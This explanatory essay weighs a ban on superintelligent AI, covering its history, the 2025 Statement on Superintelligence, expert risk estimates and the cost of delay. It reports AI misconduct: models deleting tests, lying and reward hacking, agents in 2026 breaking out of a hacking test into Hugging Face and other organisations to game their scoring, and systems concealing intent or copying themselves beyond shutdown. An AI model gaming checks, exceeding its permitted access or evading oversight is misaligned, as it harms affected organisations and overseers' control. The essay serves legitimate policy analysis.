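# Should AI systems more intelligent than humans be banned, and when could they arrive?

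## What a ban would forbid, and where the idea came from

A ban on superintelligence would make it illegal to develop AI systems that outperform people at essentially all intellectual work. Campaigners and some of the most prominent scientists in the field have called for one, and bills proposing it have been before the US Congress and the UK Parliament since September 2026. Opponents say a ban would slow innovation and hand the lead to China. Most campaigners for a ban want ordinary AI to stay legal, including programs that read medical scans, translate documents or search for new drugs. On most accounts, nobody has yet built a superintelligent system, so legislators have to describe it, guess when it might arrive and judge its dangers without an example to examine.

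### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. A single system that could keep a company's accounts, draft a contract and plan a chemistry experiment, each about as well as a person trained for the job, would be a candidate. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that substantially outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It would do those same jobs better than the best accountant, lawyer and chemist alive. A chess program that beats every human player is neither AGI nor ASI, because it can only play chess. People use these terms loosely, and some bills apply "superintelligence" to human-level systems too.

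Developers train these systems on a cluster of computers, which processes a huge body of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers, while FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or a cluster. For example, a thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days) perform 10³ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁷ = 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Regulators like to use training compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can directly determine in advance how capable the finished model will be.

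Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks a system to make some software pass its tests and the system deletes the tests, it has followed the literal request but not the programmer's intent. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. This could happen if a system copied itself onto computers its developers cannot reach, because switching off the original would not stop the copy. A misaligned system is not necessarily out of control, since people may still be able to switch it off. Supporters of a ban fear a system that is both misaligned and too capable to stop.

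A ban makes it illegal to develop or deploy a class of system, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. A pause is a temporary halt that lasts until a set date or until rules are created. A licence system allows only developers approved by a regulator to do the work. A speed limit lets development continue but slows it, or makes each step depend on safeguards. Some campaigns ask only for a speed limit. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 petition led by popular video creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

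These instruments overlap in practice. A ban that ends once developers prove their systems safe is close to a very strict licence, and a pause that lasts until rules are written is effectively a ban if nobody writes them. The instruments differ mostly in who has to act for development to go ahead, and in what happens if nobody does.

### From Butler to the pause letter

The idea of banning machines that might surpass their makers is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler, later a novelist, applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He thought that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that man would become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected machines to treat people kindly, because they would depend on people to feed, repair and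 reproduce them. He still demanded "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, but one argument in his letter still applies. He answered the objection that people could no longer live without machines by saying that this only proved their servitude had begun. Without the satire, his point is that banning something gets harder the longer an economy has relied on it.

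A century later, the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war, wanted the opposite. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), usually dated to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and researchers now discuss this as recursive self-improvement.

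The argument has a gap, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so the process could slow down instead of exploding. But if Good was right, a law passed only after the first such machine exists would probably come too late.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention humans need make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who quote him often drop. Good (1962) thought it desirable that there eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. Late in life he changed his mind. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should now read "extinction". He believed international competition would prevent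 people from stopping the machines from taking over. Such competition is still among the main objections to a ban.

Bill Joy, cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a case much closer to today's in an essay for Wired (2000). He grouped robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves. A self-copying organism or machine can spread from a single accident, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Builders also wouldn't need rare materials or a state laboratory, as the makers of nuclear weapons did; knowledge might be enough. Joy rejected defensive shields as either unachievable in time or as dangerous as the threat. That left "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He thought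 an intelligent robot was possible by 2030.

As precedents, Joy cited biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the 1972 convention, and the 1993 chemical weapons convention. He acknowledged that a ban on the newer technologies would be harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests leave measurable radioactivity, and the military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are fairly separate. The newer technologies are thoroughly commercial, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on privacy and expose trade secrets. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) answered in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. He and Joy agreed that the dangers were real but disagreed about whether anyone could stop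 the technology, and much of the present dispute is still about that.

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who was building an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, predicted that disagreement over whether to build godlike machines would lead to a war late this century that would kill billions of people. In *The Artilect War*, a paper from about 2008, he forecast a split between "Cosmists", who want to build the machines, and "Terrans", who want to prevent it. The Terrans fear that the machines would come to see people as pests, and they object that the builders are gambling with everyone's lives, not only their own. The Terrans have a motive to strike first because they must act before the machines exist. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, so they have a motive to prepare.

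That number deserves little weight, because he got it by extrapolating from deaths in major wars, from the Napoleonic Wars through the two world wars, which gave him hardly more than three data points. The votes he took after his talks are more interesting. When he asked whether humanity should build the machines despite the risk of extinction, his audiences usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60, though they were not a representative sample of the public. De Garis said he was ambivalent himself, and he saw earlier than most that consent would be part of the argument.

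Prohibition became front-page news in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general. They listed examples of technologies that society had already held back: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more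 dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics.

Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the first signatories, and the institute's count later reached 31,810. The laboratories kept training larger models. Musk himself founded a competitor, xAI, as TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* noted three years later. The letter also did not specify how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4", so a laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to set the threshold itself.

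The letter also contains an early proposal for a speed limit, quoting OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. In October 2023 the institute backed a third measure, licensing, in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice. Within one year it had backed a pause and licensing, but had not yet asked for a ban.

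### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement is one sentence: "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence ..." Both conditions have to hold. The prohibition would stay if scientists agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely but the public did not want it, or if the public wanted it but scientists did not agree that it could be developed safely.

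Unlike the 2023 letter, the Statement has no end date. It applies to a kind of system that does not yet exist, whereas the letter applied to the next model after GPT-4. The Statement would therefore have required a laboratory to stop work on the day it appeared only if that work counted as developing superintelligence. It also covers development as well as release. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", which is a weaker demand because a company could still build the system and keep it in the laboratory.

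Even the organisers have not kept to one definition. In the preamble, they describe systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The phrase is "most cognitive tasks" in the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026. A system that outperformed everyone on only two thirds of cognitive tasks would meet the second definition but not the first. The difference does no harm in a petition, but a court would have to choose between the two definitions.

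The list of signatories is unusually broad. It includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Hardin counts five Nobel laureates among the first signatories, including the economist Daron Acemoğlu. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed alongside Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two conservative media figures. Evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the Pope, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex also signed. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* interpreted the choice of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to reach Donald Trump's movement while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI.

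It is safe to say that more than 70,000 people have signed the Statement, but published totals differ. The institute announced it with several hundred names and by that evening claimed more than 15,000. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 within weeks. In late July 2026 the counter on the Statement's own site stood at 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of open letters gives 134,015 for the same Statement, and the institute does not explain the difference.

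Signatures reveal little about public opinion, but the institute also released a US poll alongside the Statement. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and that people can control it, and 73% supported robust regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who favoured the unregulated status quo, including people who were undecided or wanted light rules. The 64% figure is the relevant one for a ban, and it comes from an organisation that is campaigning for a ban.

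Russell signed, but denied that this was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. He is partly right, because under a prohibition with exit conditions, developers know what they would have to show. But by the definitions above, it is still a conditional ban. Safety evidence alone would not lift it. Scientists at large and the public would also have to agree, and no single developer can bring that about.

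### Why legislators took it up in 2026

In March 2026 a coalition that included the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA published a declaration of 34 principles on AI. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the Statement's two conditions among the declaration's demands. The idea now had the support of organised groups as well as famous individuals. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reported in July that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a ban. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems.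 Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign the request, but he said that the industry might have to slow down and would have to avoid the appearance of collusion between laboratories in doing so. Companies that fear being accused of collusion have a reason to want a government to set the terms. Earlier in the year the US government had blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, then reversed the orders. Such improvised interventions leave unclear who may stop a model and on what grounds. By September world leaders were discussing the race at the United Nations. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

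A bill turns the slogan into choices that somebody has to make. Anyone deciding whether to support one needs a view on six of them:

1. How likely is superintelligence to cause a catastrophe, and is the danger great enough to justify prohibition where ordinary safety rules might do?
2. What would people lose in health, income and security for each year of delay?
3. How soon could such systems arrive, and how long does that leave to pass a law and build the means to enforce it?
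4. Where should the legal line lie: at what a system can do, at the computing power that went into it, or at some combination?
5. How could governments detect and stop violations, including in countries that refuse to join?
6. Should the prohibition ever end, on whose judgement, and would a speed limit achieve the same at a lower cost?

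## Judging whether the danger justifies a ban

The argument for a ban concerns one kind of accident, in which people build a system more capable than themselves, its goals differ from theirs, and they cannot undo the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, gave the best-known version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for MIRI to prevent this. They make a weaker claim than the book does, that alignment is far from guaranteed to succeed and that even a 10% chance of extinction is too high.

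The argument has five steps:

1. Developers can build superintelligent systems, perhaps soon.
2. Present training methods do not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
3. People cannot correct a system that is more capable than they are once it is running in the world.
4. The failure would be permanent.
5. No regulator can tell in advance which systems are safe, so licensing cannot replace a ban.

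Steps 1 to 4 together determine how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who gives each step a 56% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 0.56⁴, or about 10%, chance of catastrophe. To reach 95%, they would need to give each step nearly 99%. So a person can doubt every step and still estimate a risk that would be alarming at a nuclear plant.

### Whether anyone can build it

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued for years that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, cannot reach human-level intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting text, and he thinks they lack a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. Many researchers share some of this doubt. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers from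 October 2026, in which 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 19.4% said that current methods are enough. In the same poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, so the respondents almost certainly defined AGI in different ways.

LeCun is sceptical that language models will lead to superintelligence, and about when it will arrive. But he expects systems that learn models of the world to succeed where language models fail, and he left Meta to build them. A ban on superintelligence would cover his route too. Recent progress doesn't support the sceptics either. Scher and colleagues point out that in five years the field went from programs that could not hold a conversation to ones that solve hard exam questions. In September 2026, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that AI systems were answering mathematical problems that had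 been open for decades.

The speed of the final advance to superhuman AI matters almost as much as whether it happens. If AI systems take over AI research, Scher and colleagues expect that they could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it recently had in six. The median AI forecasting expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of predictions, said 8%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that some programs can already propose and test changes to themselves, but he notes that this does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The case for a ban would still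 hold if progress were slow, but it would be somewhat weaker because people would have longer to notice trouble.

### Whether training can fix its goals

Training a modern AI system only selects for outputs that score well; nobody writes the system's goals into it. Many different internal goals could produce the same good scores, and they would lead to different behavior only in situations that the training did not include. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for finding energy-rich food. People evolved a taste for sweetness and later invented sweeteners that contain no energy.

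Evidence from real systems is less dramatic but more useful. Scher and colleagues cite models that lie to their users and models that "reward hack", meaning they score well by exploiting a loophole in the test. Users can still talk models into producing things that developers have tried hard to prevent. These problems are easier than aligning a superintelligence, and developers haven't solved them despite strong commercial reasons to do so.

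Some researchers think the danger is small. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers can shape AI systems more easily than evolution or parents can shape humans, because developers can read and alter every number inside a model and rerun it as often as they like. They also argued that a model should pick up human values early because those values pervade its training text. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

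But researchers can read a model's numbers without understanding them. They can find patterns inside a model that go with particular inputs or outputs, but according to Scher and colleagues, no one can say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice. Belrose and Pope are right that current models know a great deal about what people want, but the models don't always act on that knowledge. In some of the recorded failures, models broke rules that their developers had stated to them.

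A more common hope is that AI systems will do the alignment research themselves. OpenAI set up a team for this but later disbanded it, while Anthropic still pursues the idea. Scher and colleagues concede that it might work but doubt it for two reasons. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while systems strong enough to solve it would already be dangerous. The plan also requires those systems to be trustworthy, or safe to use even if they are not. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

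The underlying disagreement is about whether safety methods will keep working as models become more capable. If each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the last, methods that worked before should mostly carry over, and their flaws should show up while failures still do little harm. Yudkowsky and Soares instead think there is a threshold, the point at which a system could first defeat its overseers if it tried. Methods tested only below that threshold would get their first real test above it, much as a space probe gets its first real test when engineers can no longer reach it. Nobody has yet found a safe way to run that test, so experiments on weaker models do not settle the disagreement.

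### Whether people could still correct it

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case that people will stay in control of AI. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which is to say enormously important but slow to spread and manageable by existing institutions. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption takes decades because firms have to reorganise their work around the technology, and hospitals, airlines and banks have to satisfy regulators and insurers before using it for anything critical.

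Narayanan and Kapoor answer the loss-of-control argument by distinguishing intelligence from power. They argue that a system can do damage only with the access people give it. Before anyone gives it an important job, it has to prove itself on less important ones, where a system that took instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail. Their safeguards come from cybersecurity and safety engineering. Operators would give each system only the permissions its task requires, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to become supervision of this kind. They treat the problem of a system that only pretends to be aligned as an engineering problem for research, and see no reason to assume it can't be solved. They oppose restricting who may have powerful AI because they think this would concentrate power and leave society with single points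 of failure. They would rather make society resilient to whatever goes wrong.

This argument is strong for hospitals and banks but weaker for AI companies, which are the first users of their own models and need no approval from regulators or insurers to run them internally. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, complains in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that these companies are making their systems as autonomous as possible and cutting people out of AI development. If he is right, the checks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come too late, because the most capable system would already be at work inside the company before slow adoption elsewhere began. A good record on minor tasks is also poor evidence of how a system will behave later if it understands that it is being tested before it is given more responsibility.

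The claim that failure would be permanent has official backing, at least as a worst case. A December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, warned of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". The usual objection is that smaller disasters would come first and people would react to them. Such disasters do seem likely. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Some of the forecasters expected such events to prompt protective rules before anything far worse happened.

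Small disasters may lead governments to tighten the rules in response to failures of clumsy AI systems. But a system capable of overpowering its overseers would have a reason to give no warning until it could succeed, so people would learn from the small disasters about a different kind of failure. The correction also has to last, and a government that tightens the rules after an accident can loosen them again when a rival pulls ahead.

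### Whether a regulator could certify it

Governments license aircraft, medicines and reactors without banning them. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, proposes the same for AI, with independent experts who "monitor, test, and approve" the more powerful systems. It also argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for instance by producing a universal vaccine. If that is right, a ban would prevent AI from protecting people as well as from harming them.

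The vaccine argument works only if people control the system that designs the vaccine. It would also be much weaker if systems well short of superintelligence could design the vaccine, and most campaigners want to keep those systems legal. The case for licensing is harder to dismiss. An aviation regulator can approve an aircraft because engineers understand why wings fail and can test a wing until it breaks. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, so regulators would have no basis for approving it. They seem to be right for now. A behavioural test shows only how a model acts during the test, and Mondaq (2026) summarises research by AISI suggesting that as models grow more capable, their rule-breaking could become more damaging and harder to detect.

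That conclusion would no longer hold if researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings. Step 5 would then fail, and licensing would be better than a ban, even for someone who accepted the rest of the argument.

### What the agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports their finding that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how they would be scored and to game the scoring. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and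 found that its models had compromised three organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner that left the models connected to the internet. AISI has published findings on what it calls cheating, where a model goes beyond its task or breaks rules the testers told it about.

These incidents are good evidence for step 2. Capable systems pursued a score by acting against real companies in ways their developers did not want, and in OpenAI's case hundreds of copies worked together. The incidents are also evidence against the assumption that laboratories know what their models are doing. Anthropic found its own breaches only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look, so a regulator relying on Anthropic's reports would not have learned of them any earlier.

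These incidents are much weaker evidence for steps 3 and 4. The companies could still shut their agents down, and no one has shown that the agents wanted freedom, power or survival. The agents were taking a hacking test that required them to break into computers, but they broke into the wrong ones. In Anthropic's case, people made the first mistake. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly describe the summer's incidents as normal industrial accidents, followed by investigations and repairs, and as proof that companies should restrict what their agents can reach. Hubinger himself says the risk from today's models remains low.

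The incidents should do more to persuade people who doubt that AI systems will be misaligned than people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction. Before 2026, most examples of misaligned behaviour came from simulations that researchers had designed to provoke it. Critics could call those examples artificial, but they can't say the same of the Hugging Face incident.

### What experts estimate

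The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey took place in October 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). One question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

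AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers invited 19,874 authors from six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median for the same general question doubled to 10%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

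In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel the narrower question of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of all people die within five years. It asked separately about a world where AI remains a capable assistant and a world where, by 2030, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. A ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent the second world.

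| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers across three wordings | The same | Median 10% (general wording), mean 18.2% (all wordings) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

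"Disempowerment" covers futures in which everybody survives, so none of the AI Impacts figures is a probability of extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that framing the question this way promotes the idea of an apocalypse. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that it assigned three versions of the question at random and that each produced a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. That addresses small changes of wording, but a larger difficulty is that AI researchers have no special training in forecasting the fate of civilisation. In the 2024 survey, two descriptions of nearly the same event, machines doing all human tasks and machines doing all human jobs, produced median dates 56 years apart, which is too large a gap for respondents who had worked out a detailed view.

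Because the response rate was only 10%, worried researchers may be overrepresented. But Portfolio also notes that employees of the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried, were probably underrepresented. The survey does not show widespread demand for a halt either. Asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose slower than the current pace, 34% faster and 29% the same. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though someone can think a disaster 5% likely and still worry more about something else.

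Estimates by individuals deserve less weight, though they get more attention. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and stresses that this is his own view, not Anthropic's. Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable.

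Lists like that combine answers to different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 46% for Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. In the 2023 post that contains this figure, it is his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI; he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. The same list gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%.

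Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such numbers as a basis for policy. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire because houses burn every year, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from tested physics, but extinction by AI has neither past cases nor a tested theory to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the figures don't measure anything, but that doesn't entitle a government to treat the risk as zero, which is also an estimate and has no better support. The surveys justify treating a catastrophe as a real possibility, somewhere from one or two per cent to perhaps 20%, but they cannot narrow that range.

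### Dangers that need no misaligned system

Some supporters of a ban would want it even if alignment were solved. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence even if no AI system rebels. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work and generates most of the tax revenue, they need people less. Each employer or ministry that replaces people acts sensibly by its own standards, and nobody chooses the overall result. Once people have little left to bargain with, they may be unable to reverse the loss of influence.

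A seizure of power would be faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that, as things stand, between one and ten individuals would control the first aligned superintelligence, and others would have few means to stop them. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Mass unemployment could contribute to either outcome. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. Even assuming pragmatic safety measures, they gave power centralisation and "inequality & unemployment" each more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. However, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and the stock market can lose more than that in a bad week.

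These arguments appeal to people who find talk of extinction absurd, but they support a ban on superintelligence less directly. Systems far less capable than superintelligence could replace millions of workers or run a police state, and the ban would still allow them. Taxes, competition law and labour law would reduce those harms more, and sooner. Enforcing a ban could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues admit this risk in their own proposal to track AI chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse. These arguments best support a ban in the narrow case where a small group gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, because no later election or lawsuit could undo it.

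### What a 10% chance would justify

Scher and colleagues say that accepting a 10% chance of extinction is wholly inconsistent with how society treats other dangers, such as nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks for a reactor are roughly one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of operation and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, which is 100 times the first figure and 1,000 times the second.

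The United States has about 95 reactors, so if all of them only just met the benchmark, the chance of a damaged core somewhere in the country would also be about 1% a year. But an AI catastrophe would kill far more people. Estimates for Chernobyl run to about 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. With that toll per accident, a fleet that only just met the benchmark for large releases would cause about 4 expected deaths a year (95 × 1/100,000 × 4,000). A 1% annual chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths a year. Even if the experts have overestimated the risk a thousandfold, the danger from AI would still far exceed what nuclear regulators tolerate.

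Nuclear regulators allow reactors, but they make the operator calculate the risk from records of how pumps, valves and people fail, and they refuse a licence if the risk is too high. No developer of superintelligence could do that calculation today. Nuclear practice therefore supports banning superintelligence until the evidence for that calculation exists, but gives little support to a permanent ban.

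Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain can justify a ban from steps 1 to 4, whatever regulators can do. If the chance is 10%, the case for a ban depends mostly on steps 4 and 5. Nine times out of ten, the system would be fine, so a ban makes sense only if people could not recover from the tenth case and regulators could not recognise it beforehand. If people could recover, they could proceed, learn from the failure and repair it, as they did with aircraft. If a regulator could recognise the dangerous system beforehand, it could refuse that one licence and grant the others.

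It also needs a premise that campaigners seldom state, which is that the time would make a difference. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if developers carry on, *q* the probability if they resume after a delay, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the delay, including any dangers that the ban itself creates. Then the ban is worth having if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that a delay cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. Counting only people alive now, that saves 410 million lives in expectation. But the risk might not fall that far. Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that freezing the models would slow safety work too, because alignment researchers learn most from the most capable models. Existing models still lie and exploit loopholes, so researchers would have plenty to study for some years. However, her objection gets stronger the longer a ban lasts,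 and MIRI thinks that decades may be necessary. If the risk fell only from 10% to 9.9%, the delay would save about 8 million lives in expectation, and a long delay to medical progress could cause more deaths than that.

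## Counting what a delay would cost

Whether a ban is worth having depends on *C*, the cost of the delay, and most of that cost may be deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 60 million a year. If an aligned superintelligence would end those deaths, delaying it by a year would let about 60 million people die, or 0.73% of the 8.2 billion now alive. Extinction would kill them all, so if we count only people now alive, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would justify the delay, but cutting it to 9.5% would not.

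By this count, a ten-year ban would lose 600 million lives, so it would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 7.3 percentage points to save as many. Someone who puts the risk at 10% expects 820 million deaths from going ahead, about as many as ordinary causes produce in 14 years. A ban longer than 14 years would therefore lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the risk entirely. The limit is under three years at a 2% risk and about 27 years at 20%. MIRI thinks alignment may take decades. A ban that long makes sense for someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely, but it is hard to justify at the median risk estimates in the surveys.

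### Varying the assumptions

This calculation makes several assumptions, and some of them change the answer a lot.

| Assumption changed | Cut in risk that a one-year delay must achieve |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 points |
| Superintelligence prevents only half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| Going ahead at once carries a 50% risk of extinction | 0.37 points |
| The people it saves live ten more years, not indefinitely | 0.15 points |
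| The catastrophe kills half of humanity, not everyone | 1.5 points |

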